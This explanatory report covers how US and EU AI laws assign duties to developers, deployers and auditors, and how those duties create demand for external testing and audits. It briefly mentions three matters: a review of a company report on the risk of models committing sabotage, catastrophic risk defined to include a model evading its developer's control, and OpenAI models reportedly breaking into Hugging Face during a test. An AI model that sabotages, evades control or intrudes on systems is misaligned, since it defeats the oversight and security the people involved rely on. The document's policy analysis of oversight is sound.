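# Who AI Laws Bind, and How Legal Duties Create Demand for External Testing

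## The parties and the kinds of external testing

External testing of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of an AI system, or the company behind it, by someone outside that company. It is also called audit, evaluation, verification or assessment, among other names. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit in Washington, treats these as closely related practices. External testing is attractive because a company that checks its own product has a conflict of interest, and because outsiders may bring expertise that its staff lack.

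Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have started to require external testing, or to push companies towards it. Their laws place most duties on the companies that build, sell or use AI, and few on the testers. A legal duty therefore typically leads a company to buy a test, and the test's quality depends partly on what the company wants from it.

A retailer in New York City might screen job applications with software it bought from a vendor. The software scores each applicant, and recruiters call the top scorers. *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) forbids the retailer to use the tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how the tool treats groups by sex, race and ethnicity. This example involves three parties: the retailer, the vendor and the audit firm. What must each of them do, and who can punish them for failing to do it?

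The retailer has nearly all the legal duties. It has to make sure the audit has been done, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before the software assesses them. The city can fine it up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. Applicants also keep any right they have to sue. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert for the law firm's clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

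The vendor has no duty to arrange an audit but may commission one, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The department's rule, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), gives an example in which an employer asks its vendor for an audit and the vendor passes data from several employers to an auditor. In such a case, the employer, which the city can fine, may have played no part in choosing the auditor.

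The hiring law's requirements all apply to employers and employment agencies, and none apply to the audit firm. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, but the rule does define independence. The firm must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit it must not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a financial interest in either. If the firm turns out not to be independent, the retailer has no valid bias audit, and the retailer faces the fine. The firm may still have to answer to its customer, or to people who relied on its work, but under general law rather than the hiring law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) points out that auditors who work without standard practices risk liability for false assurance.

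### Names for the parties

A developer is a company that trains or builds an AI model or system. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "provider" and defines it a little differently. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or for free. A firm that orders a hiring tool from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider, even if it wrote none of the code. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, like the retailer above. The European Commission's *Article 3* is an online copy of the Act's definitions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the definitions of provider and deployer.

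Other names describe a company's place in a transaction. The external tester is any outside body that audits or evaluates an AI system or its maker, and the customer is the company that hires and pays it. The customer is usually also the duty-holder, the company that a law requires to act and can penalise if it doesn't. A vendor that pays for an audit in New York is an exception, because it is a customer but not a duty-holder.

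"Operator" is the term most likely to mislead. In the EU AI Act, it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as an overarching category that allows common provisions for all these roles while each keeps its own obligations. American usage can be much narrower. Under California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots (AI systems that talk like a person and can meet a user's social needs), an operator is anyone who offers people in California a platform for such chatbots. An employer that uses an AI hiring tool is therefore an operator under the AI Act but not under SB 243.

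A later Californian bill, AB 2023, was narrower still. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the June 2026 version excluded colleges that offer a chatbot only for teaching and employers that offer one only to their staff. Many of these would count as deployers in Europe, and therefore as operators. None of these definitions covers testers as such. The AI Act deals with testing bodies under separate terms, so a provision that binds "all operators" does not automatically bind testers.

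### Four activities that share the name "audit"

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. For legal purposes, it helps to separate four activities by what the tester receives and what it delivers.

| Activity | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
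| Compliance audit | A law or the company's own published rules, turned into checkable criteria; company records, interviews and test results | An opinion on whether the company or system meets the criteria |
| Model evaluation | Access to a model; tasks, questions or attacks to try on it | Measurements of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold |
| Conformity assessment | The AI Act's requirements for a high-risk system; technical documentation and evidence about the provider's quality management | A basis for the provider's declaration that the system conforms, with a certificate if an outside body took part |
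| Certification of a management system | A standard for running an organisation; policies, assigned responsibilities, internal records and interviews | A time-limited certificate for the organisation |

Lam and colleagues give the fullest account of a compliance audit. The auditor needs criteria precise enough to yield an unambiguous opinion, and can then either run the tests (direct assessment) or check the evidence from tests the company ran (indirect verification). Lam and colleagues, several of whom work at the audit firm BABL AI, build their own procedure on indirect verification. It is more efficient for companies with internal audit teams, and they argue that auditors judge other people's tests with more detachment than their own. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. Their argument about detachment has some force, but detachment helps only if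 the company's evidence is complete enough to judge.

The New York bias audit fits this scheme awkwardly. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool picks 40 of 100 Hispanic women and 50 of 100 people in the most-selected group, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8. The hiring law sets no pass mark for this ratio and requires no particular action on the result, although the ordinary ban on discrimination still applies. Lam and colleagues hold that an effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail. By that standard, the audit the city requires is only a published measurement.

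A model evaluation can also produce facts without reaching a verdict on them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this fact generation and distinguishes it from evidence analysis, which is judging the facts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Shlegeris suspects that the two jobs call for different skills and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. An analyst who relies on a company's confidential information may publish a conclusion without the facts behind it, so that readers have to take the analyst's word.

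Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to bring out bad behaviour, can serve different ends. As Bogen explains, a red team looking for harms that nobody foresaw needs a broad mix of people who are free to choose how they test, while one checking a particular safeguard may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. A contract that asks only for "red-teaming" doesn't specify who should be on the team or how much freedom they should have. Even a well-specified evaluation may measure the wrong thing, and CDT regards building reliable evaluations as an open technical problem.

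Conformity assessment comes from European product-safety law. It is the process of showing, before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For others, the provider must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments. If the AI is part of a product that certain other EU safety laws already cover, the 2026 amendment requires the provider to follow the procedure in those laws and include the AI Act's requirements in it.

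Of the four, certification of a management system examines the technology least directly. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. A certifier checks whether a company has assigned responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks and follows its own procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year. It is evidence that the company is well organised, but a certified company could still release a model that no outsider had tried to break.

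The independence of this work depends more on who controls it than on what it is called. Bogen asks who decides which systems are examined, what questions testers may ask, and whether the findings are made public. A paid tester whose customer decides all three is external only in a fairly limited sense.

### Four kinds of legal pressure

A law can push a company towards testing without mentioning testers. The simplest such law imposes a duty to test, which the company can usually meet with its own staff. AB 2023, for instance, required chatbot operators to assess the risks to children every year. Such a duty creates work for outsiders only when a company lacks the skill to do the testing itself or wants the credibility of an outside test.

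A different kind of duty obliges somebody to obtain a test from an external tester. The New York hiring law imposes one, and so does California's SB 1119, a sister measure to AB 2023. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the children's-safety package containing SB 1119 had been signed. According to the summary on GovBuddy, a bill-tracking site (*SB 1119*, 2026), operators must submit to an independent audit of their compliance. A digest of the bill on a CalMatters site adds that the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, which is unusual because it exposes the tester personally to criminal penalties.

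Some laws require only disclosure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires the largest developers to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. Any pressure to use them then has to come from readers who object to their absence, such as business customers, investors or journalists.

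The last kind is liability for harm, under which a company pays when its product injures someone, whether or not a law required it to test. Liability can give a company a reason to test and also a reason to keep the results to itself. A careful outside test helps the company show that it took reasonable precautions, but a report that found the fault a year before the injury helps the plaintiff. AB 2023 would have let injured children sue for damages. It would also have set separate civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a company's knowledge of a fault could have tripled the maximum penalty.

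### From duty to report

When a duty does lead to an outside test, it passes through six links: the duty itself, a contract with a tester, access to the system or the records, the test, the report, and somebody's use of the report. Later links seldom repair earlier ones. A scrupulous tester cannot find a problem in data that the customer left out. Quality can drain away at any of these points:

1. Duty: lawmakers may define the required test so narrowly that a tester who follows it faithfully still misses the harm they had in mind.
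2. Contract: the customer may choose a lenient tester, or agree a scope and a budget that rule out awkward questions.
3. Access: the customer may supply selected data, partial records or a restricted version of the model.
4. Test: the tester may lack the time, the skill or a method that measures the right thing.
5. Report: the tester may soften its findings, or state conclusions without the evidence that readers would need to check them.
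6. Use: the regulator or the public may never see the report, or may have no power to act on it.

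## Duties on developers of the most capable models

Most laws on the most capable AI models let developers decide whether outsiders test them. An exception is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York require the same companies to describe how they use outsiders, but don't require them to use any. The European Union's voluntary code calls for external evaluation, with two exemptions, and an EU public office can test models itself.

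### The Illinois audit, step by step

SB 315 passed in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The House did not amend it, and the engrossed bill (the version that left the Senate) has the same audit and penalty provisions as the enacted text, Public Act 104-0538.

The act applies to frontier developers, meaning people or private organisations that train, or start to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and only large ones need an audit. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train a model as powerful as its rivals' without needing an audit. A company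 that only uses another developer's model doesn't need one either.

The developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

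The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model) and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. The act sets the topics but lets the company decide what to say about each. If the company commits to running a particular test before every release, an auditor can check whether it did, but the auditor has much less to check if the company promises only "appropriate" precautions. The list of topics doesn't clearly rule out such wording.

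The audit covers compliance with one section of the act, the section on frameworks and published reports. The auditor has to establish whether the developer:

- published its framework, followed it and reviewed it within the year;
- issued a transparency report with each new model;
- sent the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models;
- avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

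The audit required by the Illinois act does not cover the duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections of the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations generally. The act also does not require the auditor to test a model.

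The developer chooses the auditor, subject to some conditions. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the results. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where it refers to a settled body of rules. AI safety has no equivalent yet, so for the first few years auditors will partly decide for themselves what the phrase means.

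Finding a suitable firm may be hard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert, predicts that the conditions will considerably shrink the pool of candidates in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The alert advises developers to start looking now and to consider firms from related fields such as cybersecurity auditing. The act makes no exception for developers that cannot find a suitable firm.

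Once hired, the auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, restricting note-taking and copying, and demanding confidentiality. Some of this is reasonable, since a stolen description of a model's weaknesses could do serious damage. But an auditor who can't take notes away will find it hard to check one document against another, or to defend a finding months later. The act doesn't specify who decides when a security rule obstructs the audit.

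The auditor then writes a report with seven required elements:

1. a description of whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section;
2. any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
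5. the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff had;
6. the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
7. the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The sixth element may be the most useful to outside readers, because it should show whether the auditor examined test records and interviewed staff or only read the company's policies. The signature carries less weight than the one California's SB 1119 requires, because the Illinois act doesn't put the lead auditor under penalty of perjury.

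### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of material was removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

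State officials get little more of the audit report than the public does. If the agency or the Attorney General asks for the report, the developer must provide access, but the permitted redactions still apply, so under the current text the developer initially decides what its regulator may read. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. However, another part of the act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected the state to hold some, perhaps through voluntary disclosure or as evidence gathered in a lawsuit.

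The act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no date by which the auditor must finish. If a company hires its auditor in March 2028 and receives the report on 15 September, it must publish by 15 October. If the audit instead takes until February 2029, the public waits until March 2029. The duties start later for a company that grows past the revenue threshold. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029. The framework duty applies at once, and the audit duty applies 90 days later, on 1 April.

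### Whom the Illinois penalties reach

The penalty section begins with the words "A large frontier developer that", and everything after them describes something such a developer might do or fail to do. It might:

- fail to publish or send a required document;
- make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance;
- fail to have a third party carry out the audit;
- fail to report a safety incident;
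- break its own framework.

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the act does not give private citizens a right to sue over violations.

A separate provision lets the emergency management agency charge $1,000 a day to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large developer's frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, or who doesn't correct false information in one. Although "any person" is broad, the provision concerns companies that run models, and an audit firm doesn't run them as part of an audit.

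The Illinois General Assembly set rules for how the auditor must work but no penalty for an auditor that breaks them. A firm that skims the records and certifies full compliance faces no penalty under the act's civil penalty section, and the ban on false statements covers only developers. The act also creates no auditor licence that the state could revoke. The firm could still face a claim for breach of contract, negligence or fraud, because the act leaves duties under other laws intact.

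The developer, by contrast, might face a penalty for the auditor's failings. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to have an audit performed "as required by" the audit subsection, which includes the rules on competence, independence and access. The Attorney General could argue that an audit doesn't count if the firm had a financial stake in the developer or lacked proper access. That reading seems fair, but no court has considered it, and the audit duty is still more than a year away. New York City's hiring law already treats employers this way.

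Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports and report safety incidents, but the main penalty section applies only to large frontier developers.

These penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer at the threshold of $500 million in revenue risks 0.2% of that revenue ($1 million) on a first violation and 0.6% ($3 million) on a later one. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.015% of revenue. Several violations could add up, and a published report of broken promises could cost a company more in lost customers than any fine. Still, the fines alone give a large developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit instead of a cheap one.

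The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal rules also require independent third-party audits. Congress is considering proposals with audit provisions but has enacted none.

### California and New York: describing outsiders without requiring them

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Illinois copied its thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its list of framework topics. Under the California law, a large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. It must also disclose what part third-party evaluators played in assessing each new model. Neither duty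 requires it to hire an evaluator. Latham & Watkins calls the framework provision a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to comply with the framework the developer wrote for itself. If the framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every major model for help with biological weapons, the developer risks a fine whenever it skips the test. If the framework says only that the developer will consider outside testing where appropriate, the developer risks very little by skipping it. This gives developers a reason to promise less, although their business customers may push them to promise more.

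The state might not notice if a developer broke its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that without robust third-party verification the law risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases. The argument is persuasive for breaches that leave no public trace, such as a skipped safety review, but less so for a missing transparency report, which anyone can spot. SB 53 also has other ways to uncover problems, including protection for employees who report violations and a channel for the public to report incidents.

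Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 more favourably. The report describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. Ziosi still concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. California has partly addressed this with two more laws, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed both.

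New York came closer to requiring an audit. Earlier drafts of its law included the requirement, but the final version omits it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the change to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, complaining that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

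New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Large developers must describe their use of third parties in their frameworks and disclose the role of outside evaluators with each new model. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. A regulator could use the stricter wording to reject a vague paragraph about outside testing. The penalties match those in Illinois, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they too apply only to large frontier developers.

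New York also has a new office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider extra reporting and publication requirements, so it might be able to make developers disclose more about who tested their models and what access the testers had. Requiring developers to hire an auditor would be a much bigger step, and the legislature has already removed that requirement once.

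The three state laws affect one another because they cover much the same companies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as an apparently coordinated set to which Illinois adds the audit layer. A developer will probably publish one framework for all three states. If an Illinois auditor reports that the company departed from that framework, California's Attorney General can read the published report and ask whether the same departure broke SB 53. The Illinois audit could therefore supply some of the verification that the other two laws lack, unless redactions remove the relevant passage.

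### The European Union: evaluation by the company, outsiders and the regulator

The EU's AI Act requires testing of the model itself, which none of the three state laws explicitly does. Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so the start-up that escapes the Illinois audit would be covered in Europe.

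Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The article doesn't specify who should do the evaluation. The Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing as alternatives, and a provider doesn't breach Article 55 merely by using only its own staff.

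The call for external testing comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code came out. A provider that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while one that doesn't sign must show the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, that it complies by other adequate means.

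Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in that risk, skill in evaluating models and sound information security. Signatories must give them adequate access, time and information.

The commitment has two exemptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full assessment. The provider has to show, among other things, that the new model does no better on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capability and that there is no reason to expect it to pose new kinds of risk. This exemption suits minor updates and should be harder to use for a flagship model much more capable than the last, although the provider makes the initial judgement.

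The second exemption applies when a provider looks early for suitable evaluators and can't appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The provider may then go ahead, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer that can't find a qualified auditor is in breach, so it has a strong reason to help new audit firms get started. The European exemption is more realistic about a young profession, but it means that a company that would rather not have outside testers gains nothing from there being more of them.

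The code also provides for testing after release. Signatories should give independent evaluators free access to their models for this purpose, again with an exemption for similarly safe models, and should not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly and publish what they find. These evaluators cannot bill developers for the work, so they are closer to academic researchers than to auditors, and their willingness to do it depends on funding from elsewhere.

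The code and the Illinois act have similar provisions on internal organisation but different ways of checking compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how providers should assign four responsibilities, and includes a detailed checklist. The responsibilities are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. In Illinois, an outside auditor will have to assess such arrangements every year and publish the result. The European code has no equivalent annual audit, so the AI Office is mainly responsible for checking.

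### The AI Office's own power to evaluate

The AI Office can test a model even if the provider hasn't hired an outside tester. It normally starts by asking the provider for documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information doesn't establish whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. Unlike an Illinois auditor, who is chosen by the developer and answers to it, these experts answer to the regulator.

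These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, 200 times the largest single penalty in Illinois. The fines apply to model providers, including those that refuse access for an evaluation, but not to outside evaluators that providers hire under the code.

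The office has few staff relative to its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A unit that size could examine a few models closely but would struggle to do so for each major release. The office also depends on hearing about problems. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

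The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request is the usual step before an evaluation, but the office may go no further if the answers satisfy it. The office's powers don't yet fully cover some older models, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

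As of December 2026, none of the three state laws yet requires a frontier developer to bring in an outside party. SB 53 is in force but does not require an audit. The RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audit requirement starts a year later. The European code comes closest to a working requirement, but it binds only companies that chose to sign it.

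| Law or code | Duty-holder | Is an outsider required? | How often | Who faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (SB 315) | Large frontier developer | Yes, for a compliance audit | Every year from 1 January 2028 | The developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | No, but it must describe its use of third parties | Framework review every year; disclosure with each new model | The developer: up to $1 million per violation |
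| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | No, but it must describe its use of third parties | As in California, from 1 January 2027 | The developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | No; the provider may evaluate the model itself | No fixed interval | The provider: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
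| EU code of practice | Provider that has signed | Yes, unless the model is similarly safe or no qualified evaluator is available | As part of a model's risk assessment | No separate penalty; the provider remains liable under the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Provider, which must give access | The AI Office or its appointed experts do the evaluation | When the AI Office decides | The provider, on the same scale as for Article 55 |

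## Duties on those who supply and use high-risk systems

The rules for frontier models apply to few companies. Many more build or use AI that sorts job applications, scores borrowers, recognises faces or talks to children. The EU's AI Act places many duties on these firms, but it lets providers assess their own products for most of the uses it covers. In September 2026, California enacted a law requiring independent audits of companion chatbots every two years, with operators whose revenue is below $500 million exempt until 2032. A rival bill had proposed annual audits.

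### How the AI Act divides the work

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that needs outside assessment under other EU safety laws, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may serve a use listed in Annex III of the Act. That list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

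The provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, test the system against measures chosen in advance, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also write technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete the conformity assessment. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. After the sale it must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

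The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. It must also watch for problems, tell the provider about them, and stop using a system that appears dangerous.

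Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover a retailer that screens job applicants. The deployer describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs, then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. It can do all of this without outside help.

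Importers and distributors mainly check paperwork. An importer confirms that the provider has completed the conformity assessment, written the documentation and attached the CE mark. A distributor checks for the mark, the declaration and the instructions. Neither has to test the system, but both must not supply it if they have reason to think it breaks the rules.

### When a provider must hire an outsider

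Under Article 43 of the Act, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. They check their quality management, compare their technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that their design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. The preamble to the 2026 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve outside assessment bodies.

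Even for biometrics, a provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law) or the Commission's own specifications. It must use a notified body if suitable standards don't exist or if it applied them only in part.

A vendor that sells CV-screening software to a retailer in France would use internal control, which means assessing its own system, because screening applicants falls under employment. The vendor tests the software, writes the documentation, reviews both against the Act, signs the declaration and registers the system in an EU database. The retailer then trains its recruiters to question the scores and tells applicants that it uses the software. Neither company has to hire an outside tester. New York City's hiring law imposes far fewer duties than the AI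 Act, but it requires an independent audit.

A remote biometric identification system would take a different route. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's merged text of the Act, defines it as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An example would be software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans. The definition would not cover unlocking a phone with a face, because the phone only verifies that its user is who they claim to be.

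If the stadium's use is lawful, the vendor can assess itself if it followed complete harmonised standards. If it didn't follow such standards, it picks a notified body, which examines its quality management and technical documentation and can demand further tests. If the vendor sells the same software to the police, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, so the vendor can't choose its assessor. Before it acts on a match, the stadium normally needs two competent people to confirm it separately.

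| System | Assessment route | Does an outsider take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as CV screening or credit scoring | Internal control | No |
| Biometric system whose provider fully applied the standards | The provider chooses | Only if the provider wants one |
| Biometric system for which standards are missing or only partly applied | Notified body, or a public authority if the police, immigration or asylum services will use it | Yes |
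| AI in a product under certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Often, depending on the product law |

Better standards could therefore reduce the demand for outside assessment. Once complete standards for biometric systems exist, a vendor that follows them does not need a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must consider whether enough notified bodies are available.

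Self-assessment has some advantages, since the vendor knows its software best and notified bodies could hardly examine every hiring tool and exam-marking program in Europe. But many of the Act's requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, are matters of judgement, and under internal control the vendor decides whether it has met them. An authority can later disagree and fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower, for smaller companies). How careful this threat makes vendors will depend on how often authorities ask to see the documentation.

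The provider also makes the initial decision on whether its system is high-risk. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task within a listed use, such as converting CVs to a single format, can fall outside the high-risk rules. A provider that claims this exemption must register the system and document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. A tool that profiles individuals never qualifies, so most software that ranks applicants probably doesn't either.

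### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other safety laws. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities they needed.

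The delay also makes an existing exemption more valuable. The Act applies to a system on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. If the French vendor sells its first copy in October 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers in 2028 without a conformity assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before the start date and then avoid significant design changes. Avoiding them may be hard for software that needs frequent updates, and the law does not fully settle which updates are significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

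The Omnibus left the assessment routes for Annex III unchanged. It rewrote only the third paragraph of Article 43, which covers AI in products. The assessment of such a product must now explicitly include the provider's quality management system. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the product law determines the route.

Certain product laws still let manufacturers avoid a notified body and assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they must also have applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. As with biometrics, outside assessment is necessary mainly where standards are incomplete.

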